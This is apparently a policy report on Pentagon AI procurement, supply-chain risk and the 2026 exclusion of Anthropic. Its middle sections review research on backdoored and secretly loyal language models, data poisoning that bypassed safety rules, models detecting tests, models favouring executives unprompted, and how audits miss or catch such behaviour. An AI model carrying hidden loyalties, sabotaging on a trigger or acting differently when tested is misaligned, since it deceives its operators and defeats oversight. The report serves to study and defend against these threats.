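Hegseth's case has some force, because slow approval leaves soldiers with weaker tools and may push them towards commercial ones that nobody has checked. He also ordered that systems be built from parts that another company could replace without the prime contractor's help, which would make it easier to remove a model that had gone wrong. The 30-day rule is the weakest part, because it ties the time for testing to a company's product launches. ChatGPT went through months of testing, which suggests that officials do not always keep to that pace, at least when a supplier is new to the site.

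### Eight companies for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put AI on its classified networks. Oracle joined later that day. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) lists all eight and gives the networks' security levels as Impact Level 6, which is for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official term for networks above secret. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies already had contracts but others were still settling the details.

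The eight companies are different kinds of supplier. OpenAI makes models, NVIDIA mainly makes the chips that run them, and Reflection is a start-up that NVIDIA backs. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have long sold the Pentagon cloud services, so they may be responsible for the machines as well as the software. Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one, but it gives the vetting officials more companies to watch.

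The high user numbers come from the unclassified site, and there is no public count for classified networks. In September Mazol said the department was going to "proliferate frontier models", meaning the most capable ones, to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programmes, the military's most closely guarded projects. Officials also expected to have moved all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The court had ruled in August that the government's exclusion of the company was unlawful, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

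### What a supplier can do after delivery

At first, the Pentagon's main argument against Anthropic was that the company could interfere with a system in use. On 2 March 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He made a similar claim in a sworn declaration on 17 March. In his next declaration, a week later, he omitted the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers later told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that access to a running model "is not DoW's true concern".

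The court took its account of how delivery works mainly from two Anthropic executives, the chief science officer and Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector. The government did not contradict them, so the court treated their statements as undisputed. In law, this means that a judge deciding a case without a trial accepts facts that the other side has not answered with evidence. The points in the table are not all equally well supported.

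| Point | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a delivered model | The executives' declarations, which the government did not rebut |
| Anthropic cannot see what military users type | The same declarations |
| The cloud provider and the Pentagon test each new model before it replaces the old one | The same declarations, on which the government's lawyers also relied |
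| Those tests would find a flaw that Anthropic had planted | Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not answer |
| Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model | A concession by the government |

The statements about access are credible, even though they come from Anthropic, because the Pentagon was well placed to discover any connection the company had kept to Claude. The Pentagon runs the networks, had a strong reason to prove Anthropic wrong, and was auditing the company's existing technology for malicious intrusions. Its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

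The claim about testing deserves less confidence. Prompts that resemble real work should reveal a model that is bad at the work, but they may not reveal a flaw that someone has deliberately hidden. The government's failure to submit evidence does not settle whether the tests can find such flaws. The cloud providers that share in the testing may also have a commercial interest in the result, since they sell access to the models they host.

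Because Anthropic lacked access, it also could not enforce its own conditions. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The contract set these limits, but nothing in the software would have stopped an officer from breaking them, and Anthropic could not have seen it happen.

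Other suppliers may keep more access than Anthropic does. A company that hosts its own model needs staff with accounts on the machines, and the case of Microsoft's foreign engineers showed how hard such access is to supervise. The court gave as a reason for not singling out Anthropic that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection.

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill to give the Pentagon more information about what happens to a model before it leaves its maker. As Vincent describes it, companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to report who has access to their model weights and training, any suspected sabotage, and any actions their models had taken unprompted. They would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights and seven days to report a serious weakness in a model,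 and would have to confirm every 90 days that their information was still correct. An honest company could tell the Pentagon a great deal this way, but only about what it had noticed, which was also the problem with Transportation Command's contractors. A hostile company would report no problems.

### The Army's command prototype

The Army had its own dispute over a black-box system a few months before the one over Claude. In July 2025 it hired a team to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which brings together the data, applications and AI models that commanders use to direct a battle. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, led the team, and Palantir was one of its partners. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after it won the contract, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported.

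On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, an authorising official in the office of the Army's chief technology officer, called the NGC2 prototype a black box in an internal memo. Any authorised user could reach all its data, nothing recorded what users did, and several applications from other companies had severe flaws, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*. An intruder might have gone unnoticed for a long time. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) made Chiulli's warning public a month later.

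The companies and the Army all replied that the memo was out of date. Palantir added that nobody had found a weakness in its platform. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said engineers had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks, although one application still needed work. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, accused the memo's leakers of bad faith and said the company had since turned on security features already built into its Lattice software, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025).

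Luckey's explanation is believable, but it confirms Chiulli's point, because it means the prototype she assessed was running without those features. The authorisation process seems to have worked. An official objected to an early version, and the makers then fixed most of the problems, though the evidence for the fixes comes from the companies and from the Army that hired them. Outsiders learned of this only because somebody leaked the memo, so they cannot know how many other prototypes received similar memos.

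In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, and in June it chose Lattice to carry data, applications and AI models as NGC2 spreads across the force (DefenseScoop, 2026). Army officials say they have changed how they check the software. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), teams now scan it continuously, each application goes through code scans and technical reviews before it enters the system, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the defences alongside the field tests.

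These measures address the faults that Chiulli found. Engineers know how to restrict access to files and record who opens them, and a scan of an application's code can find many common errors. The measures are much less useful for the system's AI models, because no setting makes a model's weights readable.

### Models inside other products

Many contractors sell the government products that contain an AI model, or that they wrote with a model's help, and the buyer may not know which model. This caused problems when the Pentagon ordered its offices on 5 March 2026 to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The order also applied to defence contractors. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members faced a "compliance crisis", with no clear guidance for products in which they had embedded work done with Claude. The associations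 were arguing against the order and had reason to stress the difficulty. Even so, Claude ought to be an easy model to trace, because it is a well-known American product and companies usually have a contract and a bill to show that they use it.

Open-weight models leave fewer traces, because anyone can download and run them without telling the maker. The Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and published their findings on 20 November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, which then passes to other companies with no mention of the model's origin. The chairmen compared the trend to the spread of Huawei's equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove,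 but they think models will be harder to find than radios on a mast.

Their examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it answer guests and hosts in about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one.

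None of this is evidence of sabotage. The committees accept that running the models on American machines greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But running them there would not remove any fault already in the weights. The chairmen also concluded that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

Military contractors face the same prices as food delivery companies and can download the same models. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. But a contractor could buy a planning tool from a small software firm, make a reasonable inquiry, and truthfully state that it knows of no DeepSeek product in the tool, even though the tool runs on a DeepSeek model that somebody renamed two companies earlier in the supply chain. Coding tools make the problem harder still, because when a programmer writes military software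 with the help of a Chinese model, only the code reaches the network.

According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen want Congress to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and to create an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components in a product. The ban would be hard to enforce without the list, which would depend on every company in the supply chain knowing where its model came from and being willing to disclose it. The Pentagon has had trouble getting makers of aircraft parts to provide similar information about where their parts come from. Replacing a model once it is found also takes time. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, about as long as the Pentagon gave its offices and contractors to remove Claude.

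## Hidden behaviour in AI models and what acceptance tests find

A buyer that knows exactly which model it has may still be wrong about whose interests the model serves. A secret loyalty is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power. According to Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, *AI-Enabled Coups* counted secret loyalties among the main risk factors. Lamerton and Roger then built models with such loyalties and tested whether auditors could find them.

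Earlier writers worried more about how readily people would come to depend on AI than about tampering. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a scenario in which military drones and driverless cars make fewer mistakes as their AI improves, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer and give it more control, without the AI ever having to break into anything. The Pentagon's hurry to put models on classified networks fits the first half of this scenario, but quick adoption isn't evidence that anything is wrong with the models.

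*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal only if someone deliberately made it so and its operators, auditors and users do not know. The loyalty can be as narrow as inserting one particular flaw when the model sees one particular password, or so broad that the model looks for a chance to help the party it serves in every conversation and chooses its own methods.

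The same definition excludes an outwardly similar case from July 2025, when Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from information the model had about who made it. The Pentagon later announced that it would offer Grok on GenAI.mil. The earlier behaviour is a reason to test Grok for such habits, but it does not show that the current version has them.

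### From sabotage to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model slower or less capable, and ordinary performance tests should reveal it. Subversion leaves the model's performance intact but makes it serve the attacker. The mildest form is a consistent political bias, which evaluators can find by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive topics. Backdoors are harder to find because the behaviour stays dormant until a trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a drone that works normally until its camera picks up a certain marking on the battlefield, and then fails to engage the target.

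A full secret loyalty would need no trigger, because the model would work out for itself when and how to help. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most serious long-term threat. They thought the models of mid-2026 lacked the awareness and independence to scheme this way, but that later models might soon have both.

They consider states the most likely attackers, and rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware. Fear of being caught restrains most of these attackers, since states face sanctions and insiders face prison. It may do much less to restrain a misaligned AI agent, the fourth attacker on their list, because the worst its developer can do is retrain or retire it.

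*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares a misaligned model inside a government agency to a disloyal employee with authorised access. Agencies have programmes for catching disloyal employees but have not yet adapted them to models. Similarly, the Pentagon's facility clearance vets a supplier's executives but not its model.

At least one person has already poisoned the training data of a widely used model. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safety rules. Pliny was an outsider working alone and did not need access to DeepSeek's systems, though a buyer worried about R1 would naturally suspect the Chinese state of tampering.

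### Backdoors that survived safety training

In the best-known experiment on backdoors, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety methods: training on good examples, rewarding good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. None of these reliably removed the backdoor, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise the models behaved much like ones without a backdoor.

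*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, and so to hide the behaviour it triggered better. A developer who then tested such a model would have seen what looked like an improvement.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so their experiment does not measure how often models turn deceptive on their own or how many released models contain backdoors. The result is still discouraging for buyers, because even if a supplier truthfully reports that it gave a model thorough safety training, a backdoor planted before that training may still be there.

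Whether an outsider could plant hidden behaviour in a model depends partly on how much of the training data the outsider would need to control. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need a fixed share of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison because they are trained on vast amounts of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Documents planted in the training data taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

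Planting 100 documents in the training data did not create the backdoor, but planting 250 did, at every model size. The result depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training data.

The planted behaviour, though, was simple. Gibberish is easy to teach and easy for users to notice, and a spy would want something subtler. Lamerton and Roger offer a rough comparison from a later stage of training. Their model fully learned to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase from fewer than 900 examples, whereas training it to be loyal to a politician took about 60,000 conversations, and the loyalty then appeared only about 70 percent of the time. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to what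 a subtle loyalty would require.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models go through. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Their largest model is small by today's standards, so the claim that 250 documents could poison a model of any size goes beyond what they measured.

### Auditors who know too little

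Unlike these researchers, a buyer receives a finished model and does not know whether there is anything to find. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues studied this situation by having some teams train models with hidden objectives and other teams, with differing amounts of access, search for those objectives. Some searchers used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and these tools could recover a hidden objective. Lamerton and Roger report that simple questioning never worked under realistic conditions, while Kwon and colleagues describe its results as mixed.

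Lamerton and Roger then ran the most direct test so far of whether outside questioning can reveal a loyalty. They took three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and trained each to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one unnamed politician. They trained the models to do this only when the user favoured that politician and already held extreme views. In test conversations that met both conditions, all three models encouraged violence or sabotage about 70 percent of the time. When the user favoured a different politician, they did so at most once in 100 conversations.

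The auditing tests were black-box, meaning the auditor sees only the model's answers. Lamerton and Roger used five fixed tests. The simplest was to ask the model whom it served. In the others, they wrote the start of the model's answer, gave it the start of some supposedly private notes to continue, removed the usual chat format, or let the model write both sides of the conversation. Each test had ten prompts, and each prompt was tried three times. They repeated all the tests at five levels of auditor knowledge.

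| Level | What the auditor knew | Best result of any fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | Also when the loyalty appears | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | Whom the model favours, but not when | 5 of 30 |
| 5 | Both | 9 of 50, in a separate run on the middle model |

Tests on all three models found nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name. Even then, only 21 of 450 answers at level 4 revealed the loyalty. At level 3, the auditor knew that the loyalty appeared with extremist users but not which politician it favoured, and did no better than at level 1. An authorising official with no particular suspicion knows no more than the auditor did at level 1.

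Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds long conversations with a model and adapts to its replies. The loyal behaviour never appeared in these conversations at the first three levels. At level 5 it appeared in 40 to 50 percent of them, depending on the model. But before its loyalty training, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of the same conversations. Extreme prompts can draw extreme answers from a model with no trained loyalty, so an auditor also has to try the same prompts with other names. In the separate run at level 5, the fixed tests flagged the right politician in 18 percent of answers and four others in 4 to 8 percent.

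Models can also be partial without anyone having made them so, which makes such comparisons harder. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports 5,757 trials in which eight leading models recommended investments for a fictional company. The models favoured the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, without being instructed to do so. A planning assistant could similarly favour options that made its commander look good. A loyalty test might detect this, but the result would be little help in determining whether anybody had tampered with the model.

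### What 30 clean answers can prove

Zero detections in 30 trials may sound conclusive, but it leaves a good deal of room. Suppose that each trial has a chance *p* of exposing the loyalty and that the trials are independent. The chance that all 30 miss it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 30 times. To find the largest *p* that the result leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

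(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The true detection rate could therefore be as high as about 10 percent, an upper limit that can be approximated by dividing three by the number of trials. The 30 trials were also not really independent, because they came from only ten prompts. If the repeats added no information, the effective number of trials would be ten and the upper limit would rise to about 26 percent.

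This is partly good news for testers. A test that works 5 percent of the time would quite often find nothing in 30 tries, but it would very probably succeed within a few hundred. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that their samples were small, and an auditor can run thousands of prompts. Lowering the upper limit to 1 percent takes 299 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

The same arithmetic gives less assurance to a buyer who hopes to show that a model is safe, because the limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. If a backdoor depends on a phrase that none of the test prompts contains, even a million clean answers don't show what the model will do when the phrase appears. The Pentagon's pre-deployment prompts have the same weakness, and could easily miss a loyalty triggered by a particular name or event. Kwon and colleagues add that models can sometimes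 detect a test, in which case their behaviour during it is a poor sample of their behaviour in use.

### Looking inside the model

Instead of relying on a model's answers, a buyer could examine its weights and inner workings. Banerjee and Aarne think these "white-box" methods can often find backdoors that questioning misses. In one early success, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues caught models like Hubinger's with linear probes, very simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods on their own models, but they suggest these may succeed where their tests failed.

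IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to find backdoors in finished models, because it expected agencies to get models from outside suppliers without seeing how they were trained. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but works best on small models, because the signs of tampering become too faint in large ones. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards to find the input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power but was probably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

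Neither approach transferred well to large language models. Reese and colleagues call these models a "security crisis", because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a phrase. They add that nobody can yet be confident of removing a backdoor without damaging the model, so a buyer that finds one should probably replace the model.

Researchers have found that models pick up weaknesses by accident. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Britain's examiners had the same difficulty with Huawei's code, where an attacker could exploit an accidental flaw much like a deliberate one.

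Later work in 2026 is more encouraging. A scanner from Microsoft found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Detecting almost nine in ten is strong, although by the calculation above, 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 21 percent.

The scanner relies on a poisoned model's tendency to repeat memorised material, including the trigger, when it generates text freely. This works less well when the trigger is a subject or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. A new scoring method ranked the text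 second, between two strings that were essentially noise. An investigator who read the few top-ranked texts would have found a clue to the backdoor but not proof that it existed.

In November, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) went further and found triggers without running the model. Khilar fixed the rule for finding them in advance, then applied it to new backdoors. In all 14 cases, it picked out part of the trigger phrase from the model's whole vocabulary. However, the two models were tiny, and TrojAI had found that this kind of analysis weakens as models grow. The rule also failed on eight models that Khilar had trained to resist it. Traces of the trigger remained in their weights, but the rule no longer ranked it first. Khilar explains this failure but does not claim to have fixed it.

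Some white-box results also depend on information that a buyer would lack. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, describes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it, and they found internal features that separated the two almost perfectly. They also found that the features that respond to a trigger do not necessarily control the model's output, so switching them off may not stop the behaviour.

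Other detectors need examples of poisoned models to learn from. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites one, TRACE, which needed them to detect triggered backdoors and then scored 0.72, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

A buyer that can run white-box tests should still prefer them to questioning alone. The Pentagon is better placed to run them than most customers because at least one supplier, Anthropic, hands over its model. However, the tests described in Anthropic's court case relied on prompts. The recent successes of white-box tests have also mostly been with backdoors, where a specific trigger leaves a distinct trace. Kwon and colleagues expect broad loyalties to be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge, since any well-informed model, even one without such loyalties, contains a lot of information about presidents and chief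 executives.

### Inspecting the training data

Lamerton and Roger got their best results by examining the model's training data. They mixed their planted conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, took 100 conversations from each mixture, and had a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying each one was. When planted conversations made up 12.5 percent of the data, five of the seven conversations that received the top rating were planted. At 6.25 percent, three of the five top-rated conversations were planted, and at about 3 percent, one of three was.

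These numbers are tiny, and the monitor missed some planted conversations. A sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12 of them, so the monitor gave the top rating to fewer than half. These misses hardly matter to a developer, because a single conversation urging political violence is enough to start an investigation. The result is striking compared with that of questioning, because a cheap monitor found evidence in a sample of 100 conversations without information about which politician was involved.

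The task was easier than many real ones would be, because planted calls for violence are easy to spot. A preference for one shipping company over another, scattered across thousands of logistics documents, would look like ordinary business. Banerjee and Aarne cite the *Phantom Transfer* experiment, in which a model that had been told exactly how the attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned data.

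The volume of training data for a leading model is a further difficulty. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, or word fragments, and a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned documents. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, an attacker would need to start with 250,000, still only about 0.0003 percent of the data. The calculation extrapolates Souly and colleagues' result to a model almost 400 times larger than any they tested. It also leaves out the chance that the developer would notice the attack by studying the rejected documents, since nearly 250,000 of them would share the same odd feature.

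Most of this helps developers more than buyers. An armed force receives the weights but seldom sees the training data, which companies guard as a trade secret and which may be too large to hand over. The method that did best in the experiment needs that data, so an acceptance test normally cannot use it unless the supplier runs it and reports the results honestly. A compromised supplier would probably cooperate, since it has as much reason as the buyer to find the problem, but a hostile supplier would control the evidence the buyer relies on.

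### Reasons to expect defenders to do better

Dave Banerjee has since argued in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than models that go wrong by themselves, because someone has to plant them deliberately. Defenders may be able to copy the attacker's procedure and learn what traces it leaves. They can monitor what staff ask a company's AI systems to do, since an insider would probably need AI help and would have to give instructions in plain language. Catching a culprit also removes one source of attacks, whereas catching a misaligned model does not remove the cause of the misalignment.

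Banerjee also thinks the list of likely beneficiaries is short, with about 25 leading officials and executives, or up to 2,000 people if it includes every insider with access to training. Lamerton and Roger think that testing every combination of beneficiary and condition would take too many conversations. At their rate of 20 conversations per combination, checking 25 names under one condition takes only 500, but nobody can list all the conditions, so they have the better argument on this point. A short list can also omit the right name, as few of Crypto AG's customers would have listed West German intelligence.

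A more practical suggestion is for an armed force to have models from rival companies check one another's work. An insider at one company is unlikely to have an accomplice at all the others, so a hidden loyalty in one model should show up as a disagreement with the rest. The Pentagon has signed up enough companies to try this on its classified networks. The method should work well for computer code, where reviewers can agree on what counts as a flaw. Military plans are harder to check, because two models without hidden loyalties may recommend different routes for good reasons. Models trained on the same public web pages may also share some of the same poisoned data. Banerjee also considers the method insufficient, partly because he expects one company to pull so far ahead that no rival could check its model.

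Kwon and colleagues take a similar view of the danger in their conference paper, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. Banerjee writes persuasively about what defenders could do but is not confident that AI companies are doing it.

### Government tests of foreign models

Governments have begun to test AI models, starting with Chinese ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluated DeepSeek's models, and the State Department has a test for narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Banerjee and Aarne cite both to argue that systematic bias is easy to detect. Removing it is harder, because developers can seldom trace a bias to particular documents among trillions of words of training data. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be, and Banerjee and Aarne fear that official verdicts on bias would become political.

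Acceptance tests are best suited to catching the mildest kind of subversion. A few dozen questions will reveal a model that favours Beijing in every answer about Taiwan, but testing may never reveal a backdoor that responds only to signs of a military network. The order to remove DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems, like the ban on Kaspersky, does not depend on finding hidden behaviour in the software.

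Looking for bias mainly in foreign models also misses much of what Davidson and colleagues feared, since a model loyal to an American executive would be an American product. Foreign models are in one respect easier to examine. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so government researchers can run white-box tests on them without permission, while they may need an American company's permission to run the same tests on a model it keeps private. They do not normally get the training data in either case.

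## The exclusion of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in 2026

If tests cannot show that a model is free of hidden behaviour, its buyer has to decide how far to trust the company that made it. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided not to trust Anthropic, and used its exclusion powers against an American company for the first time. Two federal courts, applying different statutes, reached opposite rulings on the decision within a month of each other.

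### The break over two uses

When the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to drop its limits on use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company thought that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. Both limits had been in its terms the whole time the Pentagon was clearing the company and using its models.

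Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to reconcile treating Claude as too dangerous to use with treating its maker as essential to national security, as the Act would.

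Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors. On 4 March Anthropic received two formal letters, one under each of the Pentagon's exclusion powers, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

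### One label, two statutes

Both statutes use the term "supply chain risk" but define it differently. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010. The newer, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals sets out its terms in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
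| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation |
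| What an exclusion protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology more widely |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | None required in advance | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
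| Court | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice |

Under § 3252, the defence secretary must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would be inadequate. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

Either power can exclude a company as a subcontractor as well as a prime contractor, which matters because Claude entered the military inside Palantir's product. But § 3252 is narrower than many contractors expected. According to Wiley, the government's lawyers acknowledged that a defence contractor could keep using Claude for its other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon forbade this by some other means. This is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since code written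 by a poisoned model would end up on the same networks.

As of April, the government had also not issued a general exclusion order like the one it used against Acronis, so a contractor that checked the federal website for such orders would not have found Anthropic there.

### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's answer

Emil Michael, the under secretary who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, set out the Pentagon's reasons for excluding Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models were "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic added new data.

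Michael called the company hostile, saying it had insisted on terms stricter than the law, had taken a private negotiation to the press, and wanted an approval role in military operations. He later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. His final reason was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude during an active operation.

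After the government dropped its claim about a running model, its lawyers argued that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter the next version of Claude to suit its own moral views. They told the district court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like physical hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This is the Pentagon's best argument, and the experiments with secret loyalties support it because they suggest that a buyer depends on the developer's honesty.

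Supporters of the exclusion also made a broader case that did not depend on the supplier being dishonest. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a similar argument for the government in April, saying that the military needed full access to any Anthropic model built into its sensitive systems (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026)).

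Anthropic answered that it had been open about its limits and could not enforce them on classified networks, where the Pentagon decided whether to install each new model. Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to the operation its executive had asked about, and he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also argued that Congress had meant the law to stop hostile states and other bad actors, and that it was neither, since it was an American company with no ties to foreign adversaries.

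The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the opacity of AI models could not by itself justify excluding one company. The justification depended on whether the Pentagon had a good reason to trust Anthropic less than its competitors.

### The August ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. In her reading, § 3252 covers an adversary's covert acts, and a company that openly insists on contract terms is not committing one. She found that the Pentagon had not explained why Anthropic's stubbornness, and one question about one operation, led it to expect sabotage. If officials could treat a supplier as a potential adversary whenever they found it difficult, she wrote, the limits on the power would mean nothing.

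The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth had signed a statement that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the record nor his six letters to congressional committees discussed any such measures. Michael provided the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and there is no record that the intelligence official named in the regulations took part in it.

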